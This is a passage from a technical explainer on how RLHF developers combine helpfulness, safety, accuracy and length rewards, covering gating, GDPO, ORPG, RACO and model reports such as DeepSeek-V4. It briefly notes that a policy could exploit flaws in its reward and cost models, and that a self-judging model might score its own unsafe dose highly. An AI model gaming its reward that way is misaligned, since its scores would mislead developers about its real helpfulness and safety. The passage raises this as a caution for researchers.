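Several methods have since replaced the limit on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence in safety, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. A constraint on the distribution can distinguish a policy that always gives B from one that alternates between A and C. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

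### Gated rewards

A gated reward counts only if another reward has reached a threshold t:

gated helpfulness = helpfulness if safety ≥ t, otherwise 0

With t at 0.4, B earns 0.45, while A and C each earn 0. A mixture of A and C also averages 0, so B earns more than the mixture under a gate, whereas the mixture beats B under an average limit. The gate removes the reward for an unsafe response's helpfulness but does not forbid the response.

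Meta used an early form of gating in its chat models, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. Before a final rescaling, the three responses would earn:

| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Not tagged | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

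The refusal wins on a tagged prompt and the partial answer wins on any other.

A gate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the score it uses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all the unsafe ones. Switching between two scores can also lower the policy's reward when its responses become safer. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05.

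Giving a reward of 0 below the threshold removes that step, but a safety score of 0.39 then gets the same reward as a score of 0.1, so the reward doesn't guide the policy towards the threshold. Developers can fix this by also rewarding the gating score itself. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reward correct answers and add a bonus for a short response only if its answer is correct. They use this gate because training often optimizes the easier objective, in this case brevity, even when the harder one has more weight.

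Adding the gating score to the reward makes the ranking depend on weights again. When safety is added to gated helpfulness with a weight of 1, C beats B by 1 to 0.9, but with a weight of 0.5, B wins by 0.675 to 0.5.

### Transforming scores before adding them

In an ordinary sum, one very high score can hide a low one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, prevent this by transforming each score first:

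reward = log σ(helpfulness − reference) + log σ(safety − reference)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two responses' scores into the chance that one beats the other. Each objective has its own reference, the score of a response that is good enough. Each term is therefore the logarithm of the chance that the response being scored is good enough on that objective. Adding logarithms multiplies the chances, so the sum represents the chance of being good enough on all objectives.

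The paper compares a balanced response with a lopsided one:

| Response | Chance on first objective | Chance on second objective | Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | Chance on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums are equal. After the transformation, training with a drift penalty of β = 1 favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. The transformation also reduces the incentive to improve what is already good. Raising a chance from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as probable under the raw score, but only about 1% more probable under the transformed one.

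If we read the scores of A, B and C as chances of this kind, B ranks highest. Its chance of being good enough on both objectives is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, while A and C have no chance.

Multiplying the chances assumes that, for a given response, the judgements on the two objectives are independent, which may not be true. A labeller who overlooks a wrong dose may rate the response as both helpful and safe, while one who spots it may mark the response down on both. The product then understates the chance that a labeller will approve of the response on both objectives.

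The researchers used the method to train a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum improved both properties together more often than the best of nine weighted sums. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored the results, so this does not show that people would agree.

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights, but the choice of references affects the balance between objectives much as weights would. If the reference for helpfulness is low, responses easily exceed it, so the helpfulness term soon levels off and safety has more influence on training.

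### Units and spread

The effect of a weight depends on how much its score varies. If helpfulness in the example were scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, equal weights would give A a reward of 5 and C a reward of 0.5. C would beat A only if safety had a weight above 10/11, or about 0.91.

The score scales of real reward models can differ even more. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that scores for better and worse responses typically differed by 4 to 10 units in a Skywork reward model and by 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. In an equally weighted sum of the two, ArmoRM would contribute about 1% of the difference.

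GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not solve this, because it comes after the scores are added. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a component that varies a lot can still dominate the advantages, even if the developer gave the others substantial weights. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that scores that pull in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave a very small standard deviation, which magnifies noise. Across A, B and C, the standard deviation is 0.41 for helpfulness and 0.41 for safety, but only 0.02 for their equally weighted sum. That is why B's shortfall of 0.05 became an advantage of −1.41. One remedy is to rescale the scores separately before adding them.

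Objectives rated on the same scale can still have unequal influence on a summed reward, because those with more varied ratings change the sum more. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of human ratings, the standard deviation was 1.27 for correctness but 0.65 for coherence, since most responses were coherent. Equal weights would give correctness about twice the influence of coherence. Correctness and helpfulness also had a correlation of 0.94, so adding both to the reward counts nearly the same quality twice.

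In GRPO, an objective's influence depends on how much its scores vary among responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) found that two responses to the same HelpSteer2 prompt tended to get similar ratings for complexity, with a correlation of 0.65, while their ratings for correctness were unrelated. Correctness varies 1.8 times as much as complexity across the whole dataset, but roughly 3 times as much among responses to one prompt. Rescaling by the dataset's overall spread would therefore leave complexity with less influence than intended.

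### Who sets the weights?

The developer usually sets the weights for all of a model's users. Some systems let users set their own, but the numbers are hard to choose without seeing the results. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. A policy trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may still not behave as that user intended.

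For example, with the three responses and no drift penalty, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 0.75 to 0.55 changes nothing, because A wins with either weight. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 switches the policy from A to C. A drift penalty makes the change more gradual, but *SURF* (2026) shows that evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced trade-offs.

The best weights also depend on the training method. When Wang and colleagues tested weighted sums of the same kinds of score, the best weight on helpfulness was 0.5 for picking the best of several responses and 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

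Kim and colleagues suggest offering a small set of finished policies instead. Their method lays out a grid of possible weights, trains a new policy only where the existing ones might fall too far short, and removes redundant ones. A developer or user can then compare actual responses. The method guarantees a nearly optimal policy for every set of weights, but it has the same limitation as weighted sums. In the example, a policy that always gives A and another that always gives C would together cover every possible weighting, so nobody would be offered B.

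Other designs trade off objectives without hand-chosen weights. In ArmoRM, the people and models that labelled the preference data indirectly set the weights. Limits and gates require a threshold, such as Llama 2's 0.15. A threshold is easier to explain than a weight, but choosing one still means deciding how much risk to accept.

### What one number hides about disagreement

A single overall preference label mixes people's disagreements about quality with their disagreements about priorities. In the *Safe RLHF* study, crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged these separately. Some of the disagreement about overall preference was evidently about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

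Raters can disagree about an objective even when it is scored separately. *Poolwise* measured how well one HelpSteer2 rater's scores matched those of the others and found a reliability of 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. An average coherence rating is therefore a much weaker predictor of any one person's judgment than an average correctness rating, but a weighted sum does not account for this difference.

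A Bradley–Terry score also cannot distinguish mild shared preferences from strong opposing ones. If 60% of labels favour A over C, A scores about 0.41 higher. This could be because everyone slightly prefers A, or because 60% of people strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer C. A policy that maximises the score gives everyone A in both cases.

The two columns of scores for A, B and C could also represent the satisfaction of two groups of users. B would then be the answer that both groups find tolerable, but no weighting of the groups would select it.

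## Does it help to keep the rewards separate during training?

A weighted sum or a gate combines several rewards into one number before GRPO computes advantages. Developers can instead keep the rewards separate for longer by computing advantages for each reward and adding them, computing a parameter update for each reward and combining the updates, or training several policies and choosing between them afterwards.

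The main experiments on these options used policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and only two or three rewards at a time. Their results may not carry over to much larger models, or to a rubric with 30 criteria.

### Normalising each reward first

Suppose a policy writes two responses, and a program gives each response one point for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It assigns the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. (These figures use n − 1 in the standard deviation. Using n gives ±1 in both cases.) Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that a response that meets both aims should get a stronger update than one that meets only one.

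Their method, GDPO, changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
2. It adds the results, multiplying each by a weight if the developer wants some rewards to count more.
3. It rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

If one response meets both aims and the other meets neither, each reward now contributes ±0.71, and the sum is ±1.41 before the third step. If the better response meets only one aim, the sum is ±0.71. The third step also makes training more stable, since some runs without it failed to converge.

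Separate normalisation gives more credit for rarer successes. Take four responses, with n in the standard deviation:

| Response | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO treats the first three responses alike. GDPO prefers the first because only one response was correct, while two were short.

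If every response in a group meets exactly one of two equally weighted yes-or-no aims, the policy learns nothing from that group, whether the rewards are normalized separately, as in GDPO, or summed first. The paper slightly overstates GDPO's benefit here. It says GDPO would produce non-zero advantages for three responses that each have a total reward of 1, where the first two meet one aim and the third meets the other. But the first reward gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, the second gives −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, and they cancel.

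GDPO also magnifies the penalty for rare failures. If 15 of 16 responses are short enough, the remaining one gets −3.87 for its length, and the others get about +0.26 each. This may be partly why policies trained with GDPO so seldom break length limits.

### Results on tool calls

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a policy writes structured commands that other software can run. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt, and repeated each run five times. One reward was 1 if the response followed the required format and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how closely the tool names and parameters matched the correct ones. The scores below are averages on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test.

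| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO's accuracy was 2.6 points higher than GRPO's on the smaller model and 1.7 points higher on the larger one. Leaving out the division severely hurt format compliance, though it seems a simpler way to keep a gap of 2 distinct from a gap of 1.

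In this test, the correctness reward could vary by six points and the format reward by only one, so correctness could dominate the sum. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale and also preserves distinctions between combinations of rewards. A GRPO run with the two rewards rescaled to equal spread would have separated these effects, but the paper does not include one. The format failed completely in the run without division, which fits the idea that scale was part of the problem.

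### Results on accuracy and length

The mathematics tests do not have this difficulty, because both rewards were 0 or 1. A response earned one point for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, shows the trade-off most clearly:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
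|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. Both methods made responses shorter but left every model less accurate than before training, though accuracy fell less with GDPO.

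AIME is also where GDPO looks best. Across five test sets and three models, its accuracy was higher than GRPO's in ten of the fifteen comparisons, lower in four and equal in one. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 68.8% over the five sets and GRPO 68.3%. The paper reports no repeated training runs for mathematics, so a difference of half a point could be due to chance. Models trained with GDPO gave fewer overlong responses in all fifteen comparisons.

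The training curves suggest that GDPO is also more stable than GRPO. With the smallest model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score in about 100 steps. Accuracy dropped during those steps and then recovered under both methods. After about 400 steps, GRPO's accuracy began to fall again and its longest responses got longer, while GDPO kept improving on both measures.

### Why a smaller weight changed so little

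A developer who cares more about accuracy than brevity would naturally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried gating the length reward on correctness. The AIME results were:

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
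| Plain | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Plain | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Plain | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Gated | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Gated | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Gated | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight on the plain length reward barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. The researchers think this is because brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics.

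Under GRPO, normalisation adds to this because it can cancel the length weight. Suppose all four responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. With a length weight of w, the rewards are w, w, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both w/2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive weight. GRPO therefore pushes the policy towards short answers just as hard at a weight of 0.25 as at 1, on the problems where the policy most needs to reason at length. Cancellation can't be the full explanation, because GDPO's results also hardly changed between weights of 1 and 0.5, and GDPO applies weights after normalising, so they don't cancel in this way.

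A gated length reward is 0 for every wrong answer, so a group in which all answers are wrong no longer pushes the model to be brief. With equal weights, gating raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, which put GDPO above the starting model's 55.4%. It also led to more long responses, though still far fewer than the original 85.6%. After gating, lowering the length reward's weight relaxed the limit more noticeably, although most of the change under GDPO came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

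At equal weights, gating the reward under GRPO raised AIME accuracy slightly more than switching to GDPO with a plain reward. Combining the two helped further, as gated GDPO scored 4.4 points higher than gated GRPO and produced less than half as many overlong responses. Tuning the weight to 0.25 narrowed the accuracy gap. The gated policies were then 0.9 points apart on AIME and 0.6 points apart on average across the five test sets, though GDPO still did better on length.

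### A third reward

The only GDPO experiment with three rewards trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code. The rewards were the share of tests passed, a gated length reward, and a point for code that ran without errors. On four sets of coding problems, the models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed almost the same share of tests, with differences between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points. The GDPO model's responses exceeded the length limit 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points less often, and its code failed to run 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points less often.

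Even with separate advantages, adding the third reward to GDPO could reduce performance on an existing objective. On the Taco problems, the share of tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%. On the Codecontests problems, that share barely changed, while the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile fell from 13.2% to 2.5%.

### Combining updates instead of advantages

GDPO still adds the advantages before it calculates how to change the policy. Another option is to calculate a separate gradient for each reward. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction of change that raises the reward fastest. Two gradients can point in similar directions, so that one update helps both objectives, or they can conflict.

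Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, combine two gradients with rules that depend on how they relate. If they conflict, the method removes the conflicting part by projection. Take a pair of gradients with only two parameters, (2, 0) for correctness and (−1, 1) for brevity. To a first approximation, an update's effect on an objective is the update multiplied entry by entry with that objective's gradient, then added up. Three ways of combining the pair give different results:

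| Rule | Combined update | Effect on correctness | Effect on brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Equal standing | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Correctness first | (2, 1) | 4 | −1 |

If the two rewards have equal priority, the method removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. The correctness gradient becomes (1, 1), the brevity gradient becomes (0, 1), and the update improves both rewards. If correctness has priority, the method removes the opposing part only from the brevity gradient. This fully protects correctness, but brevity can still get worse, as it does in this example. The researchers gave helpfulness and safety equal priority, and gave correctness priority in mathematics.

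If the gradients do not conflict, projection removes nothing, but a much longer gradient can still dominate the sum. ORPG therefore shifts the balance between the gradients towards the square root of the ratio of their lengths. For gradients with lengths of 9 and 1, the target ratio is 3:1. The method moves at most a quarter of the way to that target, and less when the gradients point in less similar directions. It then rescales the result to the length of the original sum. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.8, the balance moves from 9:1 to about 6.7:1.

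### An outside test of GDPO

Fang and colleagues, who work outside NVIDIA, also compared GDPO with GRPO in their ORPG experiments. They included a newer method, GD²PO, which filters out conflicting advantages and gives prompts different weights. They did not test MO-GRPO (2025), an older method that also normalises rewards separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, repeating each run three times. The scores are averages over three sets of prompts:

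| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD²PO | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, with projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Separate gradients, with rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG (projection and rebalancing) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

GDPO beat GRPO by only 0.067 on helpfulness and 0.024 on harmlessness. The harmlessness gap was smaller than the variation between runs of either method.

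ORPG's own lead was much larger, and nearly all of its gain over the plain sum came from rebalancing. Projection was rarely needed. The helpfulness and harmlessness gradients never conflicted in the versions without rebalancing, and the full method applied a projection in an average of 6.5% of updates. One objective can evidently reduce another's influence on training even when their gradients don't conflict.

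The same reward and cost models supplied the training rewards and scored the responses in the table. The table therefore shows how well each method raised those models' scores on new prompts, but not whether people would find the responses more helpful or safer. A policy that had learned to exploit flaws in the models would also score well.

ORPG's harmlessness scores are also strangely uniform. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, scores from three evaluations of the untrained starting model had a standard deviation of 0.004 from random sampling alone. Scores from three separately trained ORPG policies had a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Training may have made the policies' responses very similar to each other, or moved them into a range where the scorer gives different responses nearly the same score. The paper does not discuss this uniformity, and someone should read the responses before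 relying on the scores.

### The same test in mathematics

In mathematics, Fang and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the same rewards as in the NVIDIA experiments. They tested each policy with a budget of 8,192 tokens, then counted how many answers would have been right if they had cut the responses off at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy, full budget | Mean length in tokens | Accuracy at 2,048 tokens |
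|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.52% | 3,165 | 43.76% |
| GRPO | 60.69% | 1,568 | 51.09% |
| GDPO | 59.35% | 1,392 | 51.94% |
| GD²PO | 60.26% | 1,456 | 52.31% |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 66.04% | 2,400 | – |
| ORPG | 66.66% | 2,554 | 47.04% |

Here GDPO was 1.3 points less accurate than GRPO at the full budget, and its responses were shorter. Under the short budget, GDPO was slightly more accurate than GRPO.

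ORPG was the most accurate method at the full budget, but its way of combining gradients explains little of its lead. Simply adding the separate gradients gave 66.04% accuracy, within 0.6 points of the full method and well above GDPO. The lead more likely comes from how Fang and colleagues set up the length objective. In ORPG and its variants, only correct responses were rewarded or penalized for their length. This works much like a gate, and gating had already raised accuracy and lengthened responses in the NVIDIA experiments. Fang and colleagues did not include GDPO with a gated length reward, which would have been the natural comparison.

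Gradient methods also take more memory and computation, since they need a full gradient for each reward. The default ORPG run for mathematics took about 22 hours on eight H200 graphics processors. That may be acceptable with two objectives. Fang and colleagues extend the rebalancing formula to more objectives in theory, but a complete rule for three or more would still need to specify what to do when some pairs of objectives conflict and others are compatible.

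### Separate gradients from preference pairs

Combining gradients does not require a reward model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, start from pairs of responses with a separate winner for each objective. One summary might win on quality and the other on brevity. Their method, RACO, computes a DPO loss for each objective, takes the gradient of each loss and combines them in three steps:

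1. It adds the gradients using the developer's weights.
2. It looks for a correction that helps whichever objective would otherwise improve least.
3. It limits each objective's share of that correction to the developer's weight, then adds the correction to the weighted gradient.

Suppose the developer gives quality a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, and the second step produces a correction that is 0.3 quality and 0.7 brevity. This correction would favour brevity, which the developer cares about less. The limit cuts brevity's share to 0.2, leaving 0.3 quality and 0.2 brevity. Only the correction's direction matters at this point, because RACO always scales its length to a set fraction of the weighted gradient's length, such as 0.4.

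The researchers proved that, under standard assumptions, RACO can converge only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted loss can converge to the same points. Any advantage must therefore come from the path training takes, including where it is when the developer stops it, rather than from a different definition of the best compromise.

One test of RACO used about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The two objectives were quality and brevity, which conflicted in the 60% of pairs where the better summary was also the longer one. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favour the better summaries more strongly, but only RACO also made it favour the shorter ones. This test used the probabilities that the model assigned to existing summaries. In a second test, judge models scored summaries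 written by the trained models for quality and faithfulness to the source, and RACO again achieved better trade-offs than the other methods.

To evaluate helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's responses with those of two other methods that train on preference pairs, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons against both methods on all four models. With more weight on harmlessness, the results were mixed, and RACO's win rate against one method was as low as 43%. The researchers attribute this to competing methods that became very harmless by giving up much of their helpfulness, which would not count heavily against them under the judge's instructions.

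All of these models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each experiment had two objectives. Chen and colleagues did not compare RACO with GDPO or ORPG. RACO trains on a fixed set of pairs rather than on scores for the model's new responses, so the comparison would have tested more than how the methods combine gradients.

### How often do objectives interfere?

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) measured how often training on several rewards improves some objectives while damaging another. It counted interference when an objective fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than random noise, while at least one other objective kept improving. It tested nine existing methods, five that combine rewards and four that combine gradients. The experiments used nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each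 task had two or three rewards.

The MATH-500 experiment rewarded correct answers, clarity (mainly a visible step-by-step layout) and conciseness. Trained on a plain weighted sum of these rewards, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to be clear and concise, but its accuracy fell from a peak of about 0.50 to 0.36. Training on accuracy alone gave a final accuracy of 0.535. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from training on the objectives together, not from the general instability of reinforcement learning.

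Lu and Jiang trained three small models with the nine methods and one of their own. Interference occurred in 19 of these 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective harmed each time. Eighteen of those 19 runs used Qwen2.5 models. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method, and the larger models showed a similar split.

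The gradient methods did not solve the problem. With MGDA, a well-known method that looks for an update that harms no objective, the two Qwen2.5 models lost up to 0.42 from their peak accuracy. The gradients often did not conflict strongly in these runs, and Fang and colleagues saw the same with helpfulness and harmlessness.

The study offers a rule for predicting which objectives will suffer. To a first approximation, a small training step changes an objective in proportion to the covariance between its score and the combined score. In other words, accuracy improves if the responses with the highest totals also tend to be the accurate ones. Here is a group where they are not:

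| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.125, so training on the total makes the policy less accurate. GRPO gives the only correct response an advantage of −1. GDPO's separate normalisation also gives it −1, before the batch rescaling, because the lack of conciseness cancels the credit for accuracy. If clarity and conciseness were gated, so that they counted only for correct answers, the totals would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the correct response would get +1.73. This is only one possible group, but it shows how a gate can protect an objective that separate normalisation does not. Lu and Jiang mention GDPO but do not test it.

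The rule missed some of the declines the researchers observed. It worked well in a test on following instructions, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and did fall. But accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. The researchers attribute this to the rule describing only a single training step.

Their reward for conciseness probably made matters worse. A response earned the reward if it was shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the threshold fell as the policy's responses got shorter. On a summarisation task with the same kind of reward, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content. A fixed limit, like the 4,000 tokens in the GDPO experiments, doesn't reward further shortening once responses fit.

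Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, monitors the covariance during training and raises an objective's weight when the covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, which suggests that it needed much more than the equal share it started with. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarisation.

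### Combining finished policies

Objectives can't interfere during training if each has its own policy. In rewarded soups, a method from 2023, developers fine-tune one copy of the same starting model for each reward, then average the copies' parameters:

final parameters = λ × helpful policy's parameters + (1 − λ) × harmless policy's parameters

A user who wants more caution can lower λ without new training. With three rewards, the method needs three training runs, while training a separate policy for every combination of weights in steps of 0.25 would take 15.

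The method relies on the observation that copies fine-tuned from the same model often remain similar enough for their average to work well. The average is not guaranteed to be on the Pareto front, and λ = 0.5 may not feel like an even balance. The copies also don't learn to resolve conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, because each is rewarded for only one of them.

Developers can also combine policies by mixing their outputs, which Chen and colleagues mention as another early approach. Mixing a policy that gives dangerous advice with one that refuses still produces some dangerous responses. Averaging the policies' parameters creates a new policy, which could in principle give a cautious, partial answer that neither original would give, but might equally give a poor version of an original's answer.

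A portfolio of complete policies, such as the one Kim and colleagues propose, avoids averaging altogether. The RACO experiments produced something similar by training five policies, one for each setting of the weights. Each policy in a portfolio has been trained to balance the objectives, and the developer can test all of them before release. An adjustable λ allows far more versions than anyone can test. At one end of its range, users get a policy trained with no regard for safety, so a developer would probably need to limit how far users can adjust it.

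## Which rewards do developers of large models report using?

Most of the experiments on combining rewards used small policies and two or three objectives. Developers of much larger models train on maths, code, search, conversation and many other tasks, and some publish reports on how they reward each task. In those reports, programs generally score whatever they can check, and language-model judges score a growing share of the rest.

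The reports are good evidence of which rewards developers use, but they seldom include tests of whether a particular reward made the model better. A new model usually also has a different architecture, more data and more computation than the one it replaces, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. Simple rules or test cases are usually enough for tasks that are easy to verify. For harder-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek has replaced scalar reward models, which need many human judgements, with a generative reward model that evaluates the policy's attempts. It now uses rubrics to prepare the training data for these tasks.

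This judge is the policy itself, so the same parameters write the responses and evaluate them. For the question about the feverish child, training might go like this:

1. The model writes several answers.
2. The same model reads the answers with the rubric and evaluates them.
3. GRPO uses the resulting scores to make the better answers more probable.
4. Reinforcement learning also trains the model as a judge, making its better evaluations more probable.

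DeepSeek does not explain how it decides which evaluations are better. DeepSeek-GRM, the company's earlier judge, was rewarded when its choice matched the label for the best response. The human annotations that remain in DeepSeek-V4's training may serve the same purpose. DeepSeek describes them as diverse and minimal in number, but gives no figure.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, a shared model makes the scoring highly robust, because the reasoning it learns for other tasks also helps it judge. The report also claims better performance from few annotations. It describes the judge in a single paragraph, with no measurements to support either claim and no comparison with a scalar reward model. The model's high benchmark scores aren't evidence for these claims either, since DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism and the optimiser and pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens.

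When the policy and the judge share parameters, no separate judge model is needed, and the judge can improve along with the policy. But they also make the same mistakes. If the model has learned that an unsafe dose is safe, it may recommend that dose and then give the answer a high score. A rubric that includes the correct dose could catch the error, but one that lists only "accurate dosing" probably would not. How much the rubrics help therefore depends on who writes them and what they contain, which DeepSeek does not describe.

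DeepSeek also gives users some choice between accuracy and length. Its models have three levels of reasoning effort, and each level had its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once) during reinforcement learning. A user who wants a quick answer can pick a lower level.

### Training specialists before combining them

DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, rather than training a single policy on all these rewards at once. Each specialist has its own fine-tuning data and rewards. More than ten of them then act as teachers for one final model, the student, in a step called on-policy distillation. This step replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek used for its previous model, V3.2.

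The student writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those of its teachers:

loss = w1 × KL(student, teacher 1) + w2 × KL(student, teacher 2) + …

KL is the same measure of distance that the drift penalty uses, and the weights reflect each teacher's importance. Suppose the correct next token is "7". A maths teacher gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.1, while a writing teacher gives each 0.5. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the student gives "7" a probability of 0.75, so including the writing teacher makes the student less likely to produce the correct answer than the maths teacher is.

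DeepSeek says the student learns selectively from the teacher that suits the task. This would require weights that depend on the prompt, but the printed formula has only one weight per teacher.

In theory, distilling several teachers into one student is still scalarisation, because it combines their rewards into a weighted sum. When training penalises drift from the starting model with strength β, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(reward/β). The ideal student multiplies its teachers' probabilities together, each raised to the power of that teacher's weight, so the weighted rewards add up in the exponent. If the weights sum to 1 and every teacher had the same starting model and drift penalty, the ideal student would match the best possible policy for the weighted sum of the teachers' rewards.

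Real specialists start from different fine-tuned models and never reach their ideal policies, so the results can differ. The practical advantage is probably that each specialist can train without interference from the others.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, gives that reason for a similar design. Its developers trained experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged the experts' parameters. They were concerned that uneven training signals could improve some areas quickly at the expense of others, and that a failure in one area could spread. They preferred not to spend time stabilising mixed training in their first attempt, but expect to work on it later. This reason is practical and does not show that mixed training would have produced a worse model.

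The two developers disagree about how to combine the specialists. DeepSeek says that merging parameters and mixed reinforcement learning both often reduce performance, and that distillation largely avoids this.

Specialist models help when different tasks compete for influence over training. They do not resolve conflicts within a single response, such as completeness versus clarity in medical advice, because a medical specialist still needs one reward for each response.

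### Kimi K2's programs and self-critique

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. The company's introduction to the model, *Kimi K2*, gives mathematics and competition coding as typical verifiable tasks, and writing a research report as one people usually consider non-verifiable.

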